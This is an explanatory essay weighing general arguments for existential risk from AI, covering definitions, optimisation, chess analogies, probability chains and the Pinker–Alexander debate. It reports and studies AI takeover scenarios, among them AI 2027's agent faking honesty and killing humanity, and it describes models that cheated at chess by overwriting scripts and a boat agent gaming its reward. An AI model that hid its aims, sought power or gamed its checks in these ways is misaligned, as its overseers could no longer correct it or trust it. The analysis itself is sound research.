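# General arguments for existential risk from AI: what optimisers, competition, institutions and history can show without a detailed scenario

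## What a general argument for AI risk is

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's control over its own future. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and by 1951 Alan Turing was telling the public to expect intelligent machines to take control eventually, as Vold and Harris recount in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021). Philosophers and computer scientists have since developed explicit arguments for the risk, but they disagree widely about how good those arguments are. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of two of the most influential arguments, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe a small group that considers extinction the default result of advanced AI, others who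 think catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against, and others who doubt the risk is even that high.

Some arguments for existential risk from AI rely on a detailed scenario, which describes the particular steps by which AI would cause a catastrophe. A general argument does not depend on any one detailed scenario. It starts from broad regularities, such as what happens when an imperfect goal is strongly optimised, how competition affects caution, how organisations fail, what happened when one group gained a large advantage over another, or what experts believe.

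### Extinction and disempowerment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), applying it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He graded risks by scope, from one person to the whole world, and by intensity, from endurable to terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide local and terminal, and a thinner ozone layer global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A global catastrophe therefore counts as existential only if its damage is permanent. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, horrible as either would be.

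Existential risk includes more than the risk of extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, watches everyone so closely that no rebellion can succeed, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the loss came earlier, when the regime became entrenched. They then change the example so that people have a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition becomes awkward to apply here, because the loss may turn out not to have been permanent. They propose instead to count any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. This resolves the difficulty, but people then have to agree on what is valuable.

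Arguments about AI can use a plainer definition, in which an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. The difference that matters here is that Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which might include machines that outlived humanity. Under the plainer definition, human extinction is a catastrophe even if machines thrive afterwards.

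Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to steer what happens to them, whether or not they die. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could lead to extinction.

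Extinction and permanent disempowerment need different evidence. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why everybody dies, including people in remote places who live in different ways and would try to adapt. Predicting permanent disempowerment doesn't require this, but it does require explaining why people could never regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this to delegation, arguing that people who hand decisions to machines have not permanently lost control as long as they can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement.

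### Optimisers

An optimiser is a process or agent that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. A simple example is a chess program that compares thousands of moves and plays the one with the best evaluation. An optimiser does not need to be conscious or have ill will.

Reinforcement learning, a central technique in modern AI, produces systems by optimisation. The designer chooses a way of scoring attempts, called the reward, without specifying how to do the task. The system makes attempts, and after each round an algorithm adjusts it so that behaviour which earned more reward becomes more likely. Over very many rounds this can yield great skill. However, the reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. In an example from Bales and colleagues, a system trained on a boat-racing game was rewarded for its in-game score, and it steered in circles collecting points instead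 of trying to win the race.

Training is a search for high-scoring behaviour. The resulting system may or may not also search, pursuing a goal of its own in new situations. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them in places without monsters. That looks like a goal carried over from training, though a habit would look much the same. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects goal pursuit to emerge in capable systems because it is so useful for complicated tasks. The researcher Eric Drexler argues that people can build advanced AI without it.

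### A scenario and a general argument side by side

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a dated forecast, told largely month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI agents to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has learned to appear honest where its trainers could not check. Researchers notice warning signs, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins politicians' trust largely by being useful to them. In this ending the machines kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres (summarised in the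 Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

Compare a general argument that arrives at the same place. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. They set out a case for it in four premises:

1. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because notions such as happiness or being alive are hard to tie down in terms of physics.
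2. An agent with a slightly wrong goal and no other constraint has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. People depend on their bodies and their environment, so disruption on an extreme scale would kill them. They are also likely to object beforehand, which gives the agent a reason to remove them early.
4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent. It can act through people or through copies of itself, dismantle the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw.

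The ending of *AI 2027* depends on a committee's decision, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a second ending in which the committee decides the other way and humans stay in control. The four premises here would be unaffected by that change, because they don't depend on any particular company, date or vote. Weakening them would take a general finding about goals or restrictions, such as a reliable way to keep a powerful agent within limits. Such a finding would also rule out many scenarios at once.

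However, the general argument is harder to check than the scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague checked the scenario's dated claims and judged that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They also recorded misses, including a predicted state takeover of Chinese AI research that had apparently not happened. Nobody can check the four premises this way. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether their hypothesis is true, and they limit it to extreme optimisation, which leaves open how much optimisation would be dangerous. They also suspect that any formal model rich enough to test all four premises would be too complicated to solve.

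A simple example illustrates well what a general argument can achieve. Alice has built a rocket and pointed it straight at the Moon. Bob objects that it will miss because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. He can make this objection without knowing where the rocket will end up, and Alice can test it with a crude model, as long as the model includes the Moon's motion.

Many people still want to know the steps by which AI would cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that if they had merely asserted that a smarter system would find some way to win, "much of the value of our project would be lost". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) classifies ways in which AI might kill everyone, mainly to answer the question "but how?", which keeps coming up in policy debates. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott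 Alexander have also debated whether anyone is justified in predicting the result without knowing the steps.

### How AI Impacts sorts the arguments

*Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a wiki page from AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys machine-learning researchers, counts far fewer arguments as general. It places most arguments under four scenarios: AI agents with bad goals control the future, AI empowers people with bad goals, AI's work goes astray and causes destruction that nobody wanted, or AI speeds up destructive competition. Under "General evidence", it lists only two items that point to no specific scenario: experts expect a non-negligible risk of extinction, and AI will have large effects, which is a rough sign of danger.

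The four premises about extreme optimisation would not be general by that standard, since they concern agents with bad goals. But these "scenarios" are very broad. The one about AI agents covers fast and slow takeovers, different kinds of agent and different routes to power, so an argument for it need not rely on any particular story. It makes more sense to call an argument general if it would still hold when any single story turned out to be false. This definition includes arguments from optimisation, competition, institutions and precedent.

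AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, on the same wiki, has ten entries. The list does not group them by the regularity behind each, but most are easy to group that way.

| Argument | How it runs | Regularity behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People build very capable AI agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and lose the future to them | Optimisation |
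| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will have abilities superior to those of humans | Precedent |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI becomes so much better at making decisions that people hand most decisions over | Institutions |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | Institutions |
| Human non-alignment | People who agree today would, with far more power, choose futures that others find catastrophic | None of the four |
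| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and widens access to them | None of the four |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand the mechanisms inside the systems they train, and poorly understood technology goes wrong more often | Precedent |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition produces results that no party wants, and AI intensifies competition | Competition |
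| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects raise the chance of large risks | General even on the tight standard |
| Expert opinion | The people best placed to judge often give extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability | General even on the tight standard |

Some of these labels are debatable. The powerful black boxes argument could go under institutions, since the complaint is about how developers work. The human non-alignment argument resembles the optimisation argument with a person's goal in place of a machine's, but AI Impacts points out that it applies to anything that empowers people. The catastrophic tools argument is the closest of the ten to a scenario because it requires particular technologies to be possible.

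AI Impacts warns that these ten arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some describe the same causal pathway in different terms. For example, the competent non-aligned agents argument and the second species argument both say that AI systems will outdo people and therefore end up in charge. If superior ability did not bring power, both arguments would fail.

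### Priors, likelihood ratios and reference classes

Suppose a buyer worries that a used car's gearbox is failing. Cars of the same model and age are the reference class, the past cases that the buyer treats as similar enough to give a base rate. One in twenty of them has a failing gearbox, so the buyer's prior is 5%. The prior is the probability the buyer gives to "this gearbox is failing" before considering the new evidence. On the test drive, the gearbox grinds. Suppose that failing gearboxes grind on 60% of test drives and working ones on 10%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 60/10, or 6.

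The rule for combining them is simplest in odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%. The noise has made a bad gearbox almost five times as likely, but the gearbox is still probably fine.

If the car used to be a taxi, and one in five former taxis of this model has a failing gearbox, that reference class gives prior odds of 1 to 4, and the same noise raises them to 6 to 4, or 60%. If instead the car was never a taxi, but a friend in the back seat also heard the grinding, a buyer who multiplied by 6 a second time would get 36 to 19, about 65%, and would have counted one noise twice. It is easy to make the same mistake with arguments that share evidence, so combining them is a separate problem.

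With AI, people dispute every one of these numbers. Vold and Harris note that existential catastrophes are unprecedented, so arguments about them have to be theoretical and estimates of their timing are subjective. AI Impacts lists the rarity of extinction among its general counterarguments, on the grounds that an event that rare should start with a very low prior and that none of the reasoning that might raise it is rigorous. Someone who classes AI as a new technology will also start from a much lower base rate than someone who classes it as the arrival of a more capable species. And striking evidence can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. One would expect failures like the boat that circled for points both in a world where AI later destroys humanity and in a world where engineers fix the problem.

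### Does it hold, and does it reach?

Any general argument should be judged on whether the regularity it relies on holds and whether that regularity extends as far as an existential catastrophe. An argument can be strong on one point and weak on the other. Sienicki and Sienicki divide one kind of route to catastrophe into stages: harm begins, it spreads, attempts to stop it fail, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and then preservation or recovery fails. They stress that evidence for one stage does not automatically support the others. The circling boat is evidence about how harm begins, but it has almost no bearing on recovery.

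The argument from large impacts does poorly on both questions. It relies on the regularity that large effects bring large risks, and AI Impacts gives electricity as a good counterexample. The world would change enormously if power stations stopped, yet nobody regards electricity producers as an existential threat. "AI" also covers many technologies, and any large enough group of technologies looks momentous. The argument's reach is limited too. AI Impacts' longer version, *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), concludes only that the creation of advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence. A person could accept every step of it and still think extinction extremely unlikely.

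## Predicting the outcome without predicting the steps

Many people who expect disaster from AI admit that they don't know how it would happen. They usually defend their prediction with an analogy to chess, where a weak player can be confident of losing to a champion without being able to predict any of the champion's moves.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster with no prospect of the title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two men apart by their moves. To guess what either would do in a given position, he could only look for the best move himself, so he would make the same guess for both. He can still predict that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won, though Mr. G might win.

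Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the same reasoning to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that some facts about the future are much easier to predict than others. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. They are similarly confident that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task, though they can't say how. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developers' control, but they expect real events to unfold differently.

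The ice melts because almost every path its molecules could take leads to the same result. A chess champion, by contrast, wins by looking for a good reply to whatever the opponent does, so an opponent who blocks one plan usually meets another. The case for AI risk depends on an AI being able to adapt like this against the whole of humanity. Otherwise, if we can't predict the steps, we may not be able to predict the outcome either, as with the weather on a particular day next year.

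### What makes the prediction safe in chess

Several features of chess make it safe to bet on Kasparov, and they carry over to AI to very different degrees.

Chess players have measured strength. The Elo system gives each player a rating from past results, and the gap between two ratings implies a score for the weaker player, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

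In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives ratings of 2853 for the top player Magnus Carlsen and about 3549 for the chess engine Stockfish 14. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. The blogger, an amateur player, estimates a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen, but warns that such figures are crude when the rating gap is very large.

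No equivalent of a chess rating exists for the ability to get one's way in the world. Developers can measure an AI's skill at coding or mathematics, but they have no formula for turning those scores into a probability that it would defeat humanity. An AI may not need to be better than humans at everything, though. Stockfish easily beats every human at chess despite misjudging some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions in which the engine treats extra material as an advantage when it can never produce a win, and recommends a line that only draws.

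Such gaps are harmless only while opponents can't exploit them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, an engine that plays the board game Go better than any person. The program found one, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit it and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. KataGo's higher rating did not protect it from an opponent who had studied it closely. Developers can study their AI systems closely too, at least as long as the systems behave the same way under study as they do elsewhere.

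Chess players also have directly opposed aims, so extra skill on one side can only hurt the other. When aims aren't opposed, the same skill can help. Human players train with superhuman engines, and as titotal points out, chess websites grade people's games by how closely their moves match Stockfish's. Applying the chess result to AI therefore requires a separate argument that advanced AI's aims would conflict with people's, for instance because developers specify goals imperfectly or because power is useful for many different goals.

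The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a version of this point in a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, arguing that an AI would have to have wants in order to want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes his arguments from that time as the kind that come to mind first and have well-known rejoinders. One rejoinder is that Stockfish presumably wants nothing in the ordinary sense and still wins. But its programmers built it to beat its opponent, and nobody is trying to build an AI to beat humanity, so the disagreement about aims remains.

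Chess also has fixed rules. Both players see the whole board and know the legal moves, and neither can disable the other. Outside chess, people and machines can do things that no rule book lists. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told several AI models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. Fortune (2025) reported that many of them cheated, either by using Stockfish to pick their own moves or by overwriting the game's scripts.

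People usually cite that experiment as a warning about AI, and rightly, because the models found options that the game was supposed to exclude. But the models were the weaker side, and some of them used those options because they had almost no hope of winning at chess. Humans facing a smarter machine could similarly cut its power instead of trying to outwit it, provided they act before it can stop them.

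Chess players also start with equal forces. Stockfish with only a king and pawns would lose to an ordinary club player with a full set of pieces. Humanity would begin a conflict with the power stations, the factories and eight billion people, while an AI would begin with whatever people had connected it to. How long this advantage lasts depends on how much people hand over to AI. Having more people may not be enough to win. In 1999 more than 50,000 people, advised by strong young players, voted on moves in an online game against Kasparov, and he won a hard-fought game in 62 moves.

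Finally, Yudkowsky can be sure that Kasparov will win because Kasparov has beaten so many grandmasters, but there is no similar record for a superintelligence, which humanity has never fought. Someone who had never seen chess and knew only that one player was "very intelligent" would have reason to favour that player but not to be nearly certain, particularly without knowing how much of the game was luck. The better poker player often loses over an evening but rarely over a year, and no one knows whether a struggle for control of the world would be more like the evening or the year.

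The chess argument defeats one objection, that nobody can be confident of an outcome without knowing the steps. We can be confident that Kasparov will win because of his record of winning. Confidence in a prediction about AI has to come from arguments about what advanced systems will be able to do and what they will aim at, and those arguments may be much less reliable than a chess rating.

### How details and routes change a probability

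Every detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to be right. This follows from the conjunction rule, which holds that two things together can never be more probable than either alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which is at most P(A)

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins by quoting the ending of *AI 2027*, in which the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, lets them spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. "AI kills everyone" must be at least as probable as "AI kills everyone with biological weapons", which must be at least as probable as the same thing happening in mid-2030 with a chemical trigger. A story's probability can fall quickly as steps are added, even if each step is likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole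 story has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%.

People don't naturally predict an outcome without predicting the steps. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group estimated the chance of a break. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break, and gave higher figures, even though the first event happens whenever the second does. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

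Tversky and Derek Koehler described a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked Stanford students how likely different causes of death were for a randomly chosen American. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it 58% on average. For students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%. Splitting up unnatural causes raised their total from 32% to 53%. Spelling out how something could happen raised the estimate even though the event was the same.

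A long list of ways for AI to kill everyone could easily have this effect on readers, and Pinker has long complained that people think a disaster is more likely when they can imagine more versions of it. But the effect can also make people's estimates more accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so listing those causes brought the students closer to the truth, while listing unnatural causes took them further away. A list of AI scenarios may likewise remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or it may lead them to overrate possibilities that hardly deserve attention.

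The total risk from several routes to catastrophe depends on how the routes are related. Suppose there are five, each with a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95^5, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that at least one occurs. If instead all five depend on the same event, such as an AI escaping its developers' control, and either all of them occur or none does, the total is 5%, the same as for one route.

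AI risk probably falls between these two cases. A war escalated by automated weapons and an attack by a terrorist group require different people to do different things, but both become more likely if AI advances fast and governments respond slowly. Anyone who quotes a combined figure should say how much the routes depend on the same causes.

### The dispute over long chains of premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to the steps of the argument. It divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

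| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
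| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% the following year. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the same premises reached widely different estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad's was about 0.00002%, and Soares's was more than 77%.

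In *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022), Soares also objected to the structure of the argument, maintaining that a good outcome is the one that needs many things to go right. The state of the world has to allow people to use advanced AI well, researchers have to solve the technical problem of aligning it, and the organisation that has it has to make good decisions. Failure on any of these could be enough for disaster. If each has a 60% chance of going right, which sounds fairly hopeful, the chance that all three do is 0.6^3, or about 22%, and the chance of disaster is about 78%.

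Carlsmith's table treats safety as the default, since the disaster he describes happens only if all six premises hold, whereas Soares treats disaster as the default. Both can multiply correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about what happens when a listed condition fails. Carlsmith's product also covers only one route to catastrophe. If his third premise fails and safe AI is easy to build, people could still use that AI to start a disastrous war, and his 5% doesn't include this.

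Yudkowsky thinks that splitting a claim into stages tends to make its estimated probability too low, an error he named the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving each stage a 50% chance put Trump's overall chance at about 2%, but he won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown unusual strength, so the fourth should be easier than it looked at the start, yet forecasters often give each stage the probability it would have had on its own. They are also reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, and a list of stages can leave out other ways of reaching the same end.

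Dependence between premises can greatly change the chance that all of them are true. Suppose ten premises are each 80% likely when considered separately. The chance that all ten are true is 11% if they are independent, but could be as high as 80% if they all depend on one underlying fact. Carlsmith rightly asked for the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, but it takes discipline to imagine each new world properly. Someone judging whether AI systems will seek power has to picture a world in which such systems exist, companies badly want to use them and safe designs are much harder to make, and today's intuitions may be a poor guide to that world.

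But the bias can also make the final estimate too high. A sceptic who thinks a premise has a 1% chance may write 10% because 1% seems arrogant, which makes the final product ten times larger. Yudkowsky could also choose Silver's forecast as an example because it failed. Sixteen other well-known Republicans ran for the nomination, and the same method would have correctly given most of them a tiny chance.

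It is reasonable to keep the stages and check the resulting estimate against others. Splitting the claim into stages shows where people disagree, which would be hidden if Thorstad and Soares each gave only a single number. As checks, a person can estimate the whole probability directly and do a separate calculation that splits survival into stages. If the three answers are far apart, at least one contains a mistake or a hidden assumption about the default outcome.

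### Classifying the ways AI could kill everyone

Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman take a middle course between a single story and an argument with no story. They ask of any event in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans whether an intention to kill lay behind it, and if so, who held that intention. This gives five categories, and they wrote a story for each:

- Nobody intends it. Robots gain legal rights, take over most work and become the main consumers. Solar panels replace farmland because machines pay better than people do, and humans starve.
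- States intend it. Governments program their drone fleets with "red lines", a small incursion sets off an automatic counterattack, and retaliation escalates into a world war.
- An institution intends it. Robotics companies build private forces and fight their own governments. One releases a pathogen and hopes to bargain with a vaccine that only it holds, but the bargaining fails.
- Individuals intend it. Small groups that want humanity dead rehearse an attack in realistic simulated worlds until the plan has no obvious weak points.
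- AI intends it. A social media system bribes and frightens an employee into stealing a more general AI. The two systems take control with the help of human supporters, and later use the remaining people as raw material.

The categories cover every case, because someone either intended to kill or did not, and a scenario that fits several categories goes into the first of them. The second category is wider than it sounds, because Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, under which a person who sets out to kill one victim and kills a crowd is still a murderer. A government that wanted to kill enemy soldiers and ended up killing everyone therefore counts as having intended to kill everyone.

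This arrangement solves part of the problem with detailed scenarios. If a story turns out to be wrong, its category remains possible. One story has AI companies automating most of their research in 2025, which was too early, but a company might still fight a government one day. Since no event belongs to two categories, one could add up the categories' probabilities without counting anything twice.

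However, Critch and Tsimerman don't supply those probabilities, and a complete classification is no evidence that any category contains a real danger. They also leave out extinction through falling birth rates, as well as catastrophes in which people survive without control over their future. Nearly all of their stories assume AI or robots that can do most of what people do, so one obstacle to that technology would make several categories less plausible at once.

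Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety just after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, and he later recruited Gowers as an adviser to his new institute. Gowers had planned to write mainly about the classification, but he read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day, found it better than he had expected and made it his main subject, partly because it helped him organise his thoughts. This is only one reader's reaction, but it suggests that an argument may be more helpful than a list of stories to someone who wants to know how worried to be.

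### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued publicly about many of these points in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considered debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He accepted that AI has real dangers but still thought most doom scenarios were preposterous. His first example was the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that makes paperclips and consumes human bodies as raw material. His November essay opened with the biological weapons and drones of *AI 2027*.

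Ridiculing a particular scenario barely weakens the general claim. Suppose someone gives AI a 25% chance of causing human extinction, including 0.1% for the precise ending of *AI 2027*. If Pinker persuades this person that the ending is impossible, the estimate falls to 24.9%. An objection that applies to every scenario would lower it far more. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary in the novelist's voice, mentions Pinker's objection that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, which serves as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander answers that people will hand over the power themselves. Their disagreement concerns nearly all the routes to extinction, so finding a flaw in one scenario can't settle it.

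Pinker's first general argument in his September letter was against treating intelligence as a quantity of power that grows from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This is a serious problem for the chess analogy. A chess engine can practise against itself because the rules are programmed into it, but nobody can find out how a new pathogen behaves, or how a parliament will react, just by thinking longer.

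Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later versions will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. "My argument requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this," he wrote. He added that a single scale of intelligence is less naive than it sounds, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across species of primates. Among successive AI systems, the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

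Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 both had joined a wider debate about GPT-3's failure at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone adds one to the two already there. Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such problems. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander noted that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He conceded that progress will level off eventually, but said nobody has given a good reason for it to level off just below human ability.

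Alexander has much the stronger argument on whether AI will become more intelligent than people. To conclude that it would cause extinction, one also needs some reason to think that its aims would conflict with ours and that it could overcome human resistance with what it knows and controls. Alexander's own odds reflect this. Pinker reports that he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. If superior intelligence were enough by itself, someone as sure as Alexander that it is coming would have to put the chance close to 100%.

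Pinker is less careful about dates. He notes that Alexander has given none for extinction, then cites 2027, which was about six weeks away when he wrote, as the most likely year according to *AI 2027*. But the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive. Their story puts extinction in 2030, and as Pinker acknowledges, their median dates were later than 2027. The most likely single year can still be unlikely when many other years are possible.

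### Whether anyone can test such a prediction

A critic can object that a prediction without steps can't be tested. If someone shows that an AI couldn't build a particular weapon, the believer can always answer that it would find another way. Pinker told Alexander that bets should be about verifiable predictions. According to Robbins, Pinker used his November essay to dismiss Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". Betting on extinction is also impractical, because nobody would be alive to collect if it happened.

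"It would find another way" is a good answer about Stockfish because anyone who doubts it can play a game and test the prediction against the outcome. With AI, people need tests that come before the final outcome. Some forecasts do have a deadline. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 saw maybe a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally. He included death, enslavement and collateral damage such as wars, and didn't commit to a particular route.

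A single quiet year would be weak evidence against that forecast. If Shlegeris's view implies an 80% chance of a quiet year and a sceptic's view implies nearly 100%, the likelihood ratio is 0.8. Someone who began with 50% credence in each view would then have about 44% credence in Shlegeris's. After five quiet years in a row, with the same 20% forecast each year, that would fall to about 25%.

People can also test the premises separately. Alexander's case requires AI to keep improving, and it has, but this supports only the part about ability. The cheating in Palisade's experiment bears on whether capable systems respect limits that their users take for granted. Evidence about aims is the hardest to get. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, the AI behaves well until people believe they have solved the problem, then kills them. If that is possible, good behaviour alone can't show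 whether a system is safe or is dangerous and waiting. People would need evidence that doesn't depend on the system's cooperation, such as a reliable way to read its goals from its internal workings.

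## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect goal

Developers can't write down everything that people want, so they train AI systems to optimise a proxy, which is a simpler measure used in its place. Schools use exam results as a proxy for education, and companies use survey scores as a proxy for customer satisfaction. Such proxies often work well enough until someone tries very hard to raise them.

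In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, observed that patterns in data usually break down "once pressure is placed upon" them to control something, a remark quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Neither wording specifies how bad the result will be. When a proxy is strongly optimised, it might become slightly less accurate, it might become useless, or people might end up worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. An argument for existential risk needs an extreme version of the last outcome.

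### Four ways for a proxy to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of Goodhart's law in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. A basketball coach who wants good players could run into all of them:

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal are only loosely related. A coach who picks players on height alone will get a fairly good team, but a worse one than their height suggests.
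- Extremal: the relationship changes at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Good players may own expensive shoes, but buying expensive shoes for the whole squad won't improve it.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims games the proxy. Once players learn that the coach picks on height, some will put lifts in their shoes on measuring day.

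*Embedded Agency* treats the regressional version as the easiest to deal with, because a coach who knows how well height predicts skill can lower their expectations accordingly. The extremal version is harder to anticipate. Height may predict skill reliably among all the players a coach has ever seen, but stop doing so among players the coach would find only by searching much further. A weak optimiser mostly chooses familiar options, for which people have some idea whether the proxy works, but a strong one is more likely to find options that nobody has checked.

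### When selecting harder still helps

The simplest model treats the proxy as the true value plus an error:

proxy score = true value + error

Suppose someone scores many candidates, such as job applicants or draft answers, and picks the highest. True value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and the same variance. The expected true value of any candidate is then half its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which is to multiply the score by this fraction:

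variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

If true value and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 candidates will score about 4.6 and be worth about 2.3. The best of a million will score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4. The larger search widens the gap between score and value but still finds a better candidate, so it is worth continuing to search.

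Other kinds of error are much worse. If an investment fund ranks projects by forecast profit and every forecast is off by a modest amount, the top project is probably a good one. But if one spreadsheet in ten thousand contains some extra zeros, a fund that looks at a million projects will pick the one with the most extra zeros, and that project's real profit will be about average.

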